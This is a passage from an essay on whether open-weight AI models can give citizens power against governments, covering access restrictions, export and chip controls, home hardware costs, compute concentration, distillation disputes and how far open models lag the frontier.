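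Accounts differ on how much of this was voluntary. In an executive order of 2 June, President Trump asked developers to give the government early access to their most capable models, for up to 30 days before release according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026). The order expressly did not authorise mandatory licensing. But in July CNBC reported, from two unnamed sources, that the administration was now dictating which companies could use the latest models. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* describes the claim as covering the partner lists of both Glasswing and Daybreak, OpenAI's equivalent programme. A White House official denied it, saying that decisions on releases "rest entirely with the companies", as quoted in ChinaTechNews' reprint of the CNBC report, *The Trump administration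 is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026).

The denial is hard to reconcile with the events of June. A company that has just watched the Commerce Department shut down a competitor's flagship may not feel free to refuse a request. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) makes this argument at length. The liberal think tank also suspects the administration's motives, partly because the Pentagon was already in a legal fight with Anthropic. It imagines officials secretly deciding before an election that the Republican National Committee is a trusted partner and the Democratic National Committee is not. Nobody has reported this happening, but the example is much closer to Orwell's concern than an export dispute is, because it involves a government denying a powerful tool to its domestic opponents. The public would also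 struggle to detect such favouritism, since the White House decided not to publish its framework for vetting new models (Forlini, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, August 2026).

OpenAI restricted one of GPT-6 Astra's abilities rather than the whole model. In *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, OpenAI judged that the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. It gave access for advanced cybersecurity work first to a small group of testers, with a wider group of defenders to follow through the Daybreak Blue programme. The version for ordinary subscribers refuses "advanced cybersecurity tasks", according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI also sets stricter limits for accounts it considers risky, so two people who pay for the same model may not get the same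 help.

OpenAI presented the Astra limits as its own decision under its safety rules. If CNBC's sources were right about Daybreak, officials may also have had a say in who received the full version. Either way, Astra subscribers have a frontier model without the skills that would matter most in a contest with a government's hackers. There are serious reasons to withhold those skills from the public, but without them a hosted frontier model is not a weapon that citizens hold.

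### What a download protects

Anyone with a copy of Kimi K2.7 on their own server lost nothing on 12 June. The developer cannot withdraw that copy or add a classifier to it, and Kahn points out that users can easily remove any classifiers that come with an open model. A government that wanted the model gone would have to find every copy, including those on offline drives. It could make possession a crime, which would frighten many people into deleting the file, but enforcing that law would take far more work than sending a letter to Anthropic.

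Open weights protect users less when the model is too large for their own machines. Someone who runs it on rented servers depends on a cloud company, which can close the account. The user would still have the weights but couldn't use them until they found somewhere else to run them.

Licences are a lesser worry for individuals. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, released GLM-5.2 in June under the MIT licence, which lets people use, change and share the model with hardly any conditions. Other developers set more conditions, and Shivam (2026) notes in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that open weights do not necessarily come with unrestricted rights to modify or redistribute a model. A stricter licence can keep a model out of a company's products because the company has lawyers and a business to protect, but a person who ignores the terms at home is unlikely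 to face consequences. A generous licence also doesn't commit the developer to releasing its next model on the same terms.

### The supply of new models

The most capable open-weight models come from China, which may soon control their export. On 16 October 2026 its commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's list of prohibited and restricted exports. As ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains, developers would need a licence to export the weights or core technology of a large model that meets any one of these tests:

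- training used at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations, the individual calculations a computer performs;
- the model has at least two trillion parameters, which are roughly its individual weights;
- it ranks among the world's top ten on public evaluations.

No released Chinese model is thought to have reached the first threshold, and the largest training runs used about a fifth of that amount. But ChinaTalk counts four models above the second, including Kimi K3, and expects other leading developers to cross it with their next releases. The ranking test could also apply to smaller models, because a model might qualify by placing in the top ten on a single measure, such as safety or the number of requests it handles.

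The restriction would not cover technology that is already public. It would also let foreigners keep using Chinese models through websites and apps. A developer that could not get a licence might therefore sell access to a hosted model instead of publishing the weights, and its foreign users would be as easy to cut off as Anthropic's were.

The consultation ran until 15 November, and the final rules could be narrower. But exporters had to start registering these technologies as soon as the draft appeared. It is unclear whether posting weights online counts as an export. ChinaTalk suggests it might, because the registration form has a question about exports made without a contract.

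The United States can also reduce the supply by restricting chips. It already bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies have been renting computing power in other countries. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that this remote access could provide a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 (cited in Singh, *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*). On 16 November the Commerce Department moved to close this route. Its rule requires a licence to supply chips to any data centre in the world that offers companies from China and certain other countries more computing power than about 750 NVIDIA H100 chips provide.

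The new rule is meant to slow China's AI industry and does not mention open weights, but it may delay or weaken the models that people elsewhere hope to download. Chinese-made chips could fill part of the gap, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

### Hosting sites

Users also need somewhere to get the file. The largest hosting site for open models is Hugging Face, which NVIDIA agreed to buy in September for about $12.93 billion. The site had more than 18 million users and at least 3 million models, according to company figures in UA.News' *US DOJ reviews Nvidia’s $12.9bn Hugging Face deal*.

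US Justice Department officials have asked whether buying Hugging Face would let NVIDIA capture "a fundamental distribution point for AI", in the words of NDTV's *US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. The deal had not closed by mid-November, and NVIDIA expects to complete it in the first half of 2027. Jensen Huang, then NVIDIA's chief executive, promised that the site would stay open to models and chips from across the industry, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Edges Down On DOJ Interest*. Huang resigned in November, raising doubts about whether his successor would share his enthusiasm for open models. Hugging Face's head, Clément Delangue, responded that the company would keep fighting for open-source AI, according to Mint's *What would Jensen Huang’s Nvidia exit mean for open-source AI?* (2026).

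NVIDIA has a good commercial reason to keep the site open, since people who download models need chips to run them. It could still favour models that suit its own hardware, which is a matter for competition authorities. Political pressure is a greater danger to users. Millions of people rely on the site, so it is a convenient target for a government order, whoever owns it. After a takedown, people who already had copies would keep them, and some could share them elsewhere. But newcomers would have more trouble finding the model and would have to trust that a stranger had not tampered with the weights.

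### The American plans against Chinese models

Governments can also discourage businesses from using a model without removing the file. In July 2026, as Kimi K3 drew attention in Washington, Axios reported that officials were looking for ways to make Chinese models harder for US companies to adopt without banning them. The options included regulatory pressure, limits on government purchasing and cybersecurity warnings, according to ChinaTechNews' *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), which relays the report. In 2025, the Commerce Department had considered a stronger measure, putting several Chinese laboratories on its Entity List, a trade blacklist, which would have blocked American access to their technology without a licence.

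By mid-November little of this had happened. US officials had "stopped short of restricting or taking punitive action" against Chinese AI companies, according to a Reuters report in the Straits Times, *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. The officials were discussing whether to make American firms state on their websites that they use Chinese models. Airbnb, for example, runs customer service on Alibaba's Qwen. Reuters could not tell whether the idea was gaining support.

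Government systems are the main exception. A Department of Homeland Security order excludes DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that on 20 November the Republican chairmen of two House committees called for banning all Chinese-developed models from federal systems and contract work and removing them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. The administration and Congress may ignore these recommendations.

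People could still run Qwen at home under either the disclosure plan or the chairmen's main proposals, which would affect individuals only indirectly. According to ChinaTalk, openness has won Chinese developers trust and worldwide adoption but cost them revenue. If American companies stopped using the models, those developers would have less reason to keep giving them away.

A model that someone has already downloaded is hard to take back, but the release of new models depends on Beijing, Washington and a few companies. An old model will still work for tasks that don't get harder over time, such as searching public records. But someone who relies on a model to keep out government hackers will need newer ones, and cannot count on anyone to publish them.

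## What it costs to run a model, and why the number of copies matters

A newly published model helps only the people who can run it. The first of the five conditions is that the weapon is cheap to hold and use. Downloading an open-weight model usually costs nothing. Running one copy takes a computer with enough memory, which may cost from $80 to several hundred thousand dollars. Running thousands of copies takes a data centre.

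### How much memory a model needs

To run a model at a useful speed, a computer usually has to hold all of its weights in fast memory. Their size depends on the number of parameters and on how many bits store each one:

memory in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

The division by eight converts bits to bytes. Developers often use 16 bits per parameter, and at that precision a model with 30 billion parameters takes up 60 GB, more than any gaming card holds.

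Quantization makes a model smaller by storing each number in fewer bits. Sixteen bits can distinguish 65,536 values and four bits only 16, so this is a severe kind of rounding, and a quantized model may be somewhat less accurate. But at 4 bits the 30-billion-parameter model needs only 15 GB, and it fits on one top gaming card with 32 GB. (Gaming cards suit language models because they do many simple calculations at once.)

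The rest of the card's memory holds intermediate results, which the model stores for every token (a piece of text, often shorter than a word) so that it doesn't have to process earlier text again. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), by the AI research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that a request of 8,000 tokens takes about 280 MB of this memory on Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters. At the same rate, 128,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel, would take about 4.5 GB. Kimi K2.6 compresses these results, so a model without that feature could need much more.

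The largest open models use a design called mixture of experts. Part of the network is split into many blocks, called experts, and the model uses only a few of them for each token. ThakiCloud's *Kimi K2.6* explains that this model uses 32 billion of its trillion parameters at a time, so each token takes about as much calculation as it would in an ordinary 32-billion-parameter model. But the computer must store all trillion parameters, because the next token may need different experts. The design therefore saves calculation but not memory, which home users are short of. *Silicon Showdown* (2026), a study of high-end consumer hardware, describes these machines as limited both by the memory needed to hold such models and by the computing power needed to run them quickly.

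Kimi K3, the Chinese model that set off the dispute over the July letter, reportedly has 2.8 trillion parameters. At 4 bits each, they take up 1.4 TB, which requires 44 cards of 32 GB, not counting working memory. The actual file is a little larger because it stores some numbers in more than 4 bits. Yotta Labs (2026), a company that sells cloud computing, lists it at 1.56 TB, or 49 cards. The company also says that K3 uses 104 billion parameters for each token. At 4 bits each, those alone would take up 52 GB, too much for one card.

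### What home hardware costs

The table applies the memory rule to some machines a person could buy in 2026. The last column gives the largest model whose weights would fit at 4 bits. The practical limit is lower, since the machine also needs working memory and room for its other software.

| Machine | Memory | Reported price | Largest model at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-board computer | 8 GB | $80 | 16 billion parameters |
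| Cheap new laptop | 16 GB | $227 | 32 billion |
| NVIDIA RTX 5080 gaming card | 16 GB | $2,000 | 32 billion |
| NVIDIA RTX 5090 gaming card | 32 GB | $6,250 | 64 billion |
| NVIDIA RTX PRO 6000 workstation card | 96 GB | $13,250 | 192 billion |

The two cheapest machines are examples from *LLMersion* (2026), a proposal for language lessons on home computers. It cites hobbyists who measured a 3-billion-parameter model producing about 4 to 9 tokens per second on the $80 computer, which is slow but readable. Electricity for a laptop costs about one cent an hour. Nobody has published a peer-reviewed benchmark for computers this cheap, but ordinary people can clearly afford to run some useful model.

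Graphics cards are much faster, but their prices have risen steeply. NVIDIA launched the RTX 5090 at $1,999. A Russian news report of 14 November, *GeForce RTX 5090 снова появились в продаже в США* (2026) (roughly, "The GeForce RTX 5090 is on sale again in the US"), found the cheapest at $6,250, while Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 5090 stock returns to Newegg with 21 models* put the lowest price at $6,599. At $6,250 each, the 44 cards for Kimi K3 would cost $275,000, not including the computers to house them. TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026) compared ten countries and found that graphics card prices had risen 35 percent in three months. The RTX PRO 6000 price that Wccftech (2026) reported earlier in the year may therefore be out of date.

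AI is partly responsible for the rise in graphics card prices. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GeForce RTX 5080 prices hit $2,000*, memory manufacturers have moved production from chips for graphics cards to the more profitable chips used in AI data centres. Home users are competing with data centres for the output of the same factories, so a boom in data-centre AI makes it more expensive to run models at home.

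Some computers avoid the small memory of gaming cards by letting the processor and graphics chip share one large pool. *Intelligence per Watt* (2025), a study of local models, reports that consumer machines of this kind offer 128 to 512 GB, whereas local hardware offered 10 to 20 GB in 2020. Four 512 GB machines could together hold Kimi K3. They might still run it slowly, and giving it long documents or running several copies would soon require more memory.

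### How long frontier performance takes to reach a home computer

In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that one top gaming graphics card could run models as good as the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. It compared scores on several benchmarks, including tests of scientific knowledge and ratings by users. Epoch warned that developers are more likely to tune small models than large ones for specific benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer.

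The estimate also assumed a card that cost less than $2,500. The same card now costs more than twice that, so even if the delay has not changed, fewer people can afford to be only 6 to 12 months behind.

More recent forecasts differ. The investor Tomasz Tunguz wrote in 2026 that a model running on a laptop can match a frontier model within three to four months, and that one running on a phone can do so 23 months later. He based the phone figure on a single set of programming exercises, HumanEval, on which a small model had matched GPT-4o, a frontier model from 2024. A small model may catch up on short exercises long before it can handle a large, messy program.

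Osman (2026), in *The Desktop Frontier*, expects a longer wait than Epoch AI's 6 to 12 months, although he is an enthusiast for local AI. He forecasts that one RTX 5090 will match Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 in roughly 18 months. GLM-5.2 was itself behind the frontier. Epoch reports that the best open-weight models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. If that average held for GLM-5.2, Osman's forecast would put a home card nearly two years behind the best closed models. This is one practitioner's guess about one model, but it's a reason not to treat Epoch's range as current.

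For many tasks the delay hardly matters. *Intelligence per Watt* compared local models with Qwen3-235B, a much larger open model, on real chatbot conversations from the WildChat collection. The local models won or tied 28 percent of the time in April 2024 and 78.2 percent by August 2025. *Beyond Scaling* (2026) argues that small models are already good enough for most of what a personal assistant does, such as scheduling, summarising and operating other software. It concedes that they are substantially worse at open-ended scientific reasoning, programming from vague instructions and tasks requiring wide knowledge.

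Those weaknesses matter more in a contest than in everyday tasks such as scheduling, because finding an unknown flaw in a ministry's network, or noticing that the ministry has found one in yours, is more like open-ended research.

### Why equal weights do not give equal power

A government that downloads the same model as a citizen probably has far more compute to run it on, so it can run more copies at once, run them faster and let each reason for longer before it answers.

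Longer reasoning is one of the main reasons models have improved. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models that reason at length before answering, the best score has risen by 14 points a year. Models that don't reason this way improved by only 6 points a year. Not all of the difference comes from inference compute, because developers also train reasoning models differently. But the user has to pay for the extra computation for every answer, and someone with a slow machine has to cut the reasoning short or wait.

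Repeated attempts help as well. If a model solves a problem with probability *p*, and its attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>

A model that succeeds on one attempt in five has about an 83 percent chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts. *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026) measured this effect in programming, where a model with 7 billion parameters and eight attempts matched or beat a model with 32 billion and one attempt, while using less memory, time and energy.

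That result is good news for home users. A card answering one person spends most of its time moving weights out of memory, leaving much of its computing capacity idle. It can use the same weights for eight attempts at once, so the extra seven add little time. The study covers only programming tasks with a single request, and it depends on good tests to show which attempt worked. The model cannot always write those tests itself.

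By the same formula, whoever can make the most attempts has an advantage. Suppose a model solves a problem, such as breaking into a well-defended computer, once in 10,000 tries. Eight independent attempts would have a 0.08 percent chance of success, and 30,000 would have a 95 percent chance. In practice the attempts are not fully independent, because copies of one model share its blind spots, and the defender may notice the early failures. The advantage is largest where success is easy to recognise, as in a break-in.

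At least one company already works on this scale. Anthropic said in September 2026 that its main internal research platform ran roughly 30,000 agents at once. Agents are models that use software tools to carry out tasks in many steps. This is the company's own count, and it doesn't show how much useful work the agents did or that any government runs as many. Still, a person with one gaming card cannot do anything comparable. Moonshot AI designed Kimi K2.6 to coordinate up to 300 agents, but its weights, stored at 4 bits each, fill 16 cards with 32 GB of memory each.

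Copies can also replace staff. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an Anthropic scenario in which 100 people could do the work of a 100,000-person organisation. The scenario assumes that AI has largely automated its own development, and Anthropic has a stake in such predictions. The company also notes that even a recursively improving AI could not hold elections early or learn what a drug does over decades of use without waiting. Thirty thousand copies help most with work that divides into many parts, such as testing software for flaws or reading intercepted messages.

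### One data centre in home cards

Electricity gives a rough sense of the difference in scale. Colossus 2, a data centre in Tennessee owned by Elon Musk's SpaceX, can draw about 946 MW, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). If a home card draws 500 W, that equals the draw of 1.9 million cards. Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle has since overtaken Colossus 2 as the largest site by power, at about 1,037 MW, or 2.1 million cards.

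These figures are estimates of capacity rather than actual use, and Epoch expects them to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time. For Colossus 2, that gives a range of roughly 1.4 to 2.6 million cards.

The 1.9 million cards needed to match this power would cost about $12 billion at $6,250 each, while Epoch AI puts the capital cost of New Carlisle at $35 billion. The $12 billion leaves out the computers around the cards, and such a large order would drive up the price. Still, large numbers of people could in principle own as much AI hardware as a data centre does, measured by the electricity it draws, though they would get much less from it.

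One reason is that home internet connections are slow. At 44 cards per copy, 1.9 million cards could hold about 43,000 copies of Kimi K3, but each copy would be spread over 44 homes. To produce one token, each home in turn would do its share of the calculation and pass the result to the next. If each transfer took 20 milliseconds, a token would take almost a second and a 1,000-token answer about 15 minutes, even if the calculations took no time. Chips in a data centre sit in the same rack with fast links between them. According to the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, agents rely on these links particularly heavily because they reuse long records of earlier work, which the system has to move efficiently between machines.

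Home graphics cards are also less efficient because each serves only one person. In Epoch's analysis of Kimi K2.6, a rack of 72 data-centre chips takes about 0.87 seconds to read the model's weights as many times as a 1,000-token answer requires. The same reads can serve many users at once. By Epoch's simplified calculation, which ignores various delays, the rack could answer about 870 people in 1.3 seconds, about 50% longer than it needs for one.

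This probably overstates the cost of serving one person, since a mixture-of-experts model uses only a few of its experts for each token. Sharing still has a large advantage. A home user can get a little of it by running eight attempts at once, but would have to become a small cloud provider to run hundreds of strangers' requests on the same card.

The remaining difficulty is coordination. A data centre's owner can assign all of its chips to one job. The owners of 1.9 million home cards would have to agree on a job, divide it up and check the results, while some of them switched off their machines or sent false answers. A government could also join the pool to monitor or sabotage its work.

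Pooled graphics cards would do much better if each ran its own 30-billion-parameter model. They would not need fast links between them, and people could share out tasks such as reading an archive of public records, where each document can be read separately. So a million ordinary computers can be valuable to a political movement, but they cannot act as one frontier system.

Colossus 2 belongs to a company, so a government that wanted to use it would have to rent or seize it. No single company owns most of the world's AI computing capacity. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI together had 20 to 30 percent at the end of 2025. Even Huawei's data centre at Horinger in China has only about 7 percent of Colossus 2's computing capacity, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Orwell's observation that only three or four countries could make an atomic bomb applies fairly well to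 data centres the size of Colossus 2.

Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. A pool of home graphics cards would have to grow as fast to stay the same size relative to the largest site.

### Renting and sharing

Few people need to own 44 cards, because they can rent the hardware instead. In *Kimi K3*, the rental company Vast.ai says that a server with eight NVIDIA B300 chips can run the model, and that customers can rent one and pay only for the time they use. A newspaper working through a leak might need it for a week, and renting would give it a model close to the frontier without a large purchase.

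The price of a fixed level of ability is also falling fast. *The Price of Progress* (2025) collected current and past prices for running benchmarks and found that the cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. If that continued for two years, a task that costs $100 today would cost between $1 and $4. It also found that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks has required more expensive models. Falling prices therefore help most with tasks that have a fixed standard. In a contest, an opponent gets the same savings and can spend them on a better model or more copies.

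Rents could also rise for a while. In May, Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity to run a model of fixed size was growing 3.4-fold a year, while demand appeared to be growing about 10-fold. It expected a shortage to raise the price of frontier abilities and push everyday users towards smaller, cheaper models, though it called its demand estimates highly uncertain. The November figure in Epoch's *Data Insights* is more encouraging. It shows that capacity for work by agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, but that is still below Epoch's estimate of growth in demand.

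The political drawback of renting is that users depend on a provider, which brings back the outside control they hoped to escape by choosing open weights. Thunder Compute, which sells cloud computing, writes that most teams can only use Kimi K3 through a hosted service. Someone who rents a bare server and installs the model has more control over it, but the cloud company still knows who is paying.

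This dependence is milder with open weights than with a closed model, because any company with enough chips can offer Kimi K3, and a customer rejected by one provider can go to another. If every provider at home has orders to refuse, the customer can try one in another country, though the American chip rule of November shows that governments are willing to regulate who may rent chips abroad.

A group could avoid the provider by buying its own server. Kimi K3's full file requires 49 cards, which would cost a union or association with 1,000 members about $306 per member, plus the rest of the equipment. The members could then share the server. But it would be in one room and have a large electricity bill, and police could seize it more easily than they could find 1,000 laptops.

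## Who trains open models, and how far they trail the frontier

A union that buys its own server still needs someone else to train the model it runs. The second of the five conditions is that the weapon can be made in many places, and the fourth is that it works against the best the state has. Any computer can copy an open-weight model, but only a few companies can train one that comes close to the frontier. Their decisions largely determine how far behind the frontier the public will be.

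### What it takes to train a frontier model

The chip cost of a training run depends on how much calculation it needs:

cost = operations ÷ useful operations per chip-hour × price per chip-hour

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-5, but labels the figure speculative. If a data-centre chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, the training would have taken about 46 million chip-hours, or 21,000 chips for three months, and cost about $92 million. The table applies the same assumptions to three other models.

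| Model | Released | Weights | Estimated operations | Chip rental |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | Closed | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | $690 million |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | Closed | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | $92 million |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot AI) | January 2026 | Open | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | $8 million |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | August 2025 | Open | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | $7 million |

A large university could raise $8 million, but the final training run is only a small part of the work. DeepSeek's technical report on its V3 model, from December 2024, put the rental cost of training at $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. Developers have to try many designs and data mixtures, then check that what worked in a small model still works in a large one. Many of these trials fail. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that most compute spending at AI labs goes to experiments.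 Even MiniMax and Zhipu AI (the Chinese company behind Z.ai), which can copy ideas from richer rivals, spend much more on experiments than on final runs.

A developer's annual budget is therefore a better guide to its prospects than the cost of one model. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, and Epoch AI says OpenAI outspent them by even more. Epoch AI expects frontier labs to soon have data centres that each cost tens of billions of dollars and hold millions of chips. Its *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that capital spending by the largest cloud companies has quadrupled since GPT-4 was released in 2023. Tom's Hardware reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion in 2026, though this also pays for running models and for ordinary cloud services.

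Staff are expensive too. A junior research scientist earns roughly $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Developers also have to pay for data, because text from the internet is no longer enough. To teach a model to reason or use software, they build practice environments where it learns by trial and error, which also require chips to run.

Epoch AI doubts that a poorer lab can make up for all this by being cleverer, because rich labs also hire brilliant people and can test more of their ideas. It notes that OpenAI and Google developed many of the most important innovations, including reasoning models. But it admits that the evidence is limited and that a big algorithmic breakthrough could prove it wrong.

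### What a download leaves out

Someone who downloads Kimi K3 gets the result of Moonshot AI's experiments, but not its chips, its researchers or its knowledge of what failed. People who download open models are also increasingly unlikely to get the training data. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) reports that models with available training data made up 79.3 percent of Hugging Face downloads in 2022 but only 39 percent in 2025.

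In his Astral Codex Ten essay, Scott Alexander recalls objecting in 2016 to OpenAI's original plan to be open. He and others then assumed that AI would consist of algorithms that could leak, so anyone with an open model could have become a frontier lab. They did not yet know how much would depend on compute and training.

The importance of compute supports Truthout's objection that open weights share a product but not the means of producing it. Longpre and colleagues cite earlier studies showing that "openness alone does not distribute power", because some people have far more compute, data and expertise than others. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, draws on the work of Elinor Ostrom, a political economist who studied how communities manage shared fisheries, forests and irrigation. She found that lasting arrangements tended to give most of the people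 affected a say in changing the rules. People who download a model usually have no say in what the developer trains next or whether it publishes the result, even if there are millions of them.

One exception Garrido-Merchán mentions is the BigScience workshop, a research collaboration that produced an openly licensed language model on a supercomputer provided through a public grant. But he says only a handful of firms and states have access to the clusters that frontier training needs. Unlike weights, chips are scarce, because a chip used for one group's training run can't be used for another's at the same time.

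The critics are right about production, but Orwell's poorer nations fought with rifles they had not made. Those rifles could stay dangerous for decades, while a model used in a contest soon goes out of date, so who controls production matters more for models than it did for rifles.

### Where open weights come from

Longpre and colleagues analysed 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models between June 2020 and August 2025 to find out who supplies open models. They counted at most one download of a model per user per day, because some software fetches the same file repeatedly. For their figures on recent use, they also ignored models more than a year old, because outdated programs still load many of them automatically.

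Google, Meta and OpenAI accounted for 40 to 60 percent of open-model downloads before late 2022. In the year to August 2025, Chinese developers had 17.1 percent and American developers 15.8 percent, the first time China had been ahead. DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen together had 14 percent. Models from unaffiliated individuals and online communities made up 57.6 percent.

Many suppliers of open-weight models adapt models that a company has already trained, so fewer people can make this weapon than the number of suppliers suggests. Three groups that mainly repackage models, for example by quantizing them for home computers, accounted for over 22 percent of downloads. These groups make open weights far more useful to ordinary people, but they would have nothing new to repackage if companies stopped releasing models.

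Other counts put both countries' shares much higher. The Decoder's *China wins the open model race* gives China 44.2 percent of downloads of popular new models and the United States 27.9 percent. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* quotes figures that Hugging Face (2026) published in March, which give China 41 percent and the United States 36.5 percent in the year to February 2026. Results can differ partly because a download of an adapted model may count for the person who adapted it or for the company that trained the original. *The ATOM Report* (2026), which tracks both downloads and adapted versions, found signs that some American models stay relatively popular long after release.

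Adapted versions show the same pattern as downloads. *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission on China, counted over 100,000 models derived from Qwen and described a feedback loop in which wide adoption leads to improvements, which lead to further adoption. The think tank's later count was 151,448, or 2.6 times the total for Meta. Chinese models also often have more permissive licences. Among releases with more than 20 billion parameters, 81 percent of the Chinese models had one of two very permissive licences, compared with 29 percent of the American ones.

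None of these counts shows who could challenge a frontier lab. They include image generators and small tools for sorting text, and the median model downloaded in 2025 had only 406 million parameters. The Epoch Capabilities Index is more informative. In the spring of 2026, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6, Z.ai's GLM-5 146.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2 146.5. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, several months older than any of them, scored 140.8. Some of the largest American open releases of 2026 are built on Chinese models, according to the Manhattan Institute.

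Strong open models come from a handful of companies, most of them Chinese, whose release policies are unstable. Mark Zuckerberg wrote the essay "Open Source AI is the Path Forward" in 2024, but by April 2026 Meta reportedly planned to keep its next generation closed, at least at first. Alibaba has also shown signs of moving towards closed releases. Baidu went the other way and opened its ERNIE 4.5 model after DeepSeek's success. Epoch AI thinks future releases will depend on government strategy, chief executives' beliefs and business incentives, none of which citizens control.

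### Distillation

Distillation is one reason companies with a tenth of the compute can come as close to the frontier as they do. A developer sends a stronger model many tasks, saves its answers and trains another model to produce similar ones. If the answers include reasoning steps, the new model learns to imitate those too. This spares the developer much of the trial and error that went into building the stronger model.

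DeepSeek distilled R1, its reasoning model, into smaller Qwen models. The version with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6 percent on AIME, a mathematics competition, against 79.8 percent for R1. The version with 1.5 billion parameters scored 28.9 percent. Epoch AI concludes that distillation can probably cut the compute needed for broadly similar abilities several-fold, but doubts that it makes up for a tenfold disadvantage in compute. Distilled models may also do better on familiar benchmarks than in general use.

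On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling Claude without permission. Its report *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that they used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributes over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and says the companies used resellers that spread requests over large networks of accounts. It also says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

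Anthropic says it identified the companies from network addresses, account metadata and, in some cases, corroboration from other firms. Outsiders cannot check most of this evidence, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accused. Anthropic also says DeepSeek asked Claude for censorship-safe answers to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train its own models to steer conversations away from those subjects. This matters for the rifle comparison because, if it is true, people who downloaded those models received some of Claude's abilities along with a tendency to avoid those subjects, which suits the Chinese government.

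The American government later made a similar accusation about Kimi K3. According to the Manhattan Institute, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said that Moonshot AI had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to build it. The claim is harder to assess because Fable 5 had been suspended for a time, and had been public for less than three weeks in total when Kimi K3 came out in July. That could still be long enough to collect output for a late stage of training. According to Epoch AI, about 4 billion tokens of output are enough to distill DeepSeek-R1, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude.

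In NVIDIA's July letter, the industry defends distillation as part of a long tradition of building on existing technology. Anthropic agrees that the technique is legitimate, and says that frontier labs routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also complained specifically about covert distillation on an industrial scale, writing that "open source is not open season on American IP", as quoted by TechRadar. The disagreement is over where to draw the line, which Lichtenberg (2026) says has been debated for years. Closed developers are not well placed to complain, since they trained their own models on the writing of much of humanity.

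Distillation keeps open developers partly dependent on closed ones, because they need a stronger model to query. If closed labs block their accounts or offer the best models only to selected organisations, open models may fall further behind. In his July statement for Anthropic, Amodei argues that distillation can bring Chinese developers within a few months of the American frontier but not level with it. He wants to limit their access to chips and Claude, so he has reason to emphasise both, but Epoch's analysis points to the same conclusion.

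### How long the lag is

The most often quoted figure for the open-weight lag is Epoch AI's estimate of four months, an average of daily lags from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, Epoch took the best open-weight model then available and counted the time since the last date on which the frontier was not clearly better than that model. The average lag from January 2023 to October 2025 was three months.

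The result depends on what "clearly better" means. Benchmark scores are uncertain, so Epoch recalculated them many times from random samples of the results. Its test is generous, counting an open model as having caught up if it beats the older frontier model in at least 5 percent of those samples. If the open model's best-estimate score must be higher than the frontier model's, the average lag grows to six months. Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6 when Moonshot AI released it in April 2026, slightly below the 153.5 of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which was five months older.

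A third calculation gives an even longer lag of almost seven months. The average gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and the best score has been rising by 14 points a year. Four months is therefore at the low end of what Epoch's own data support.

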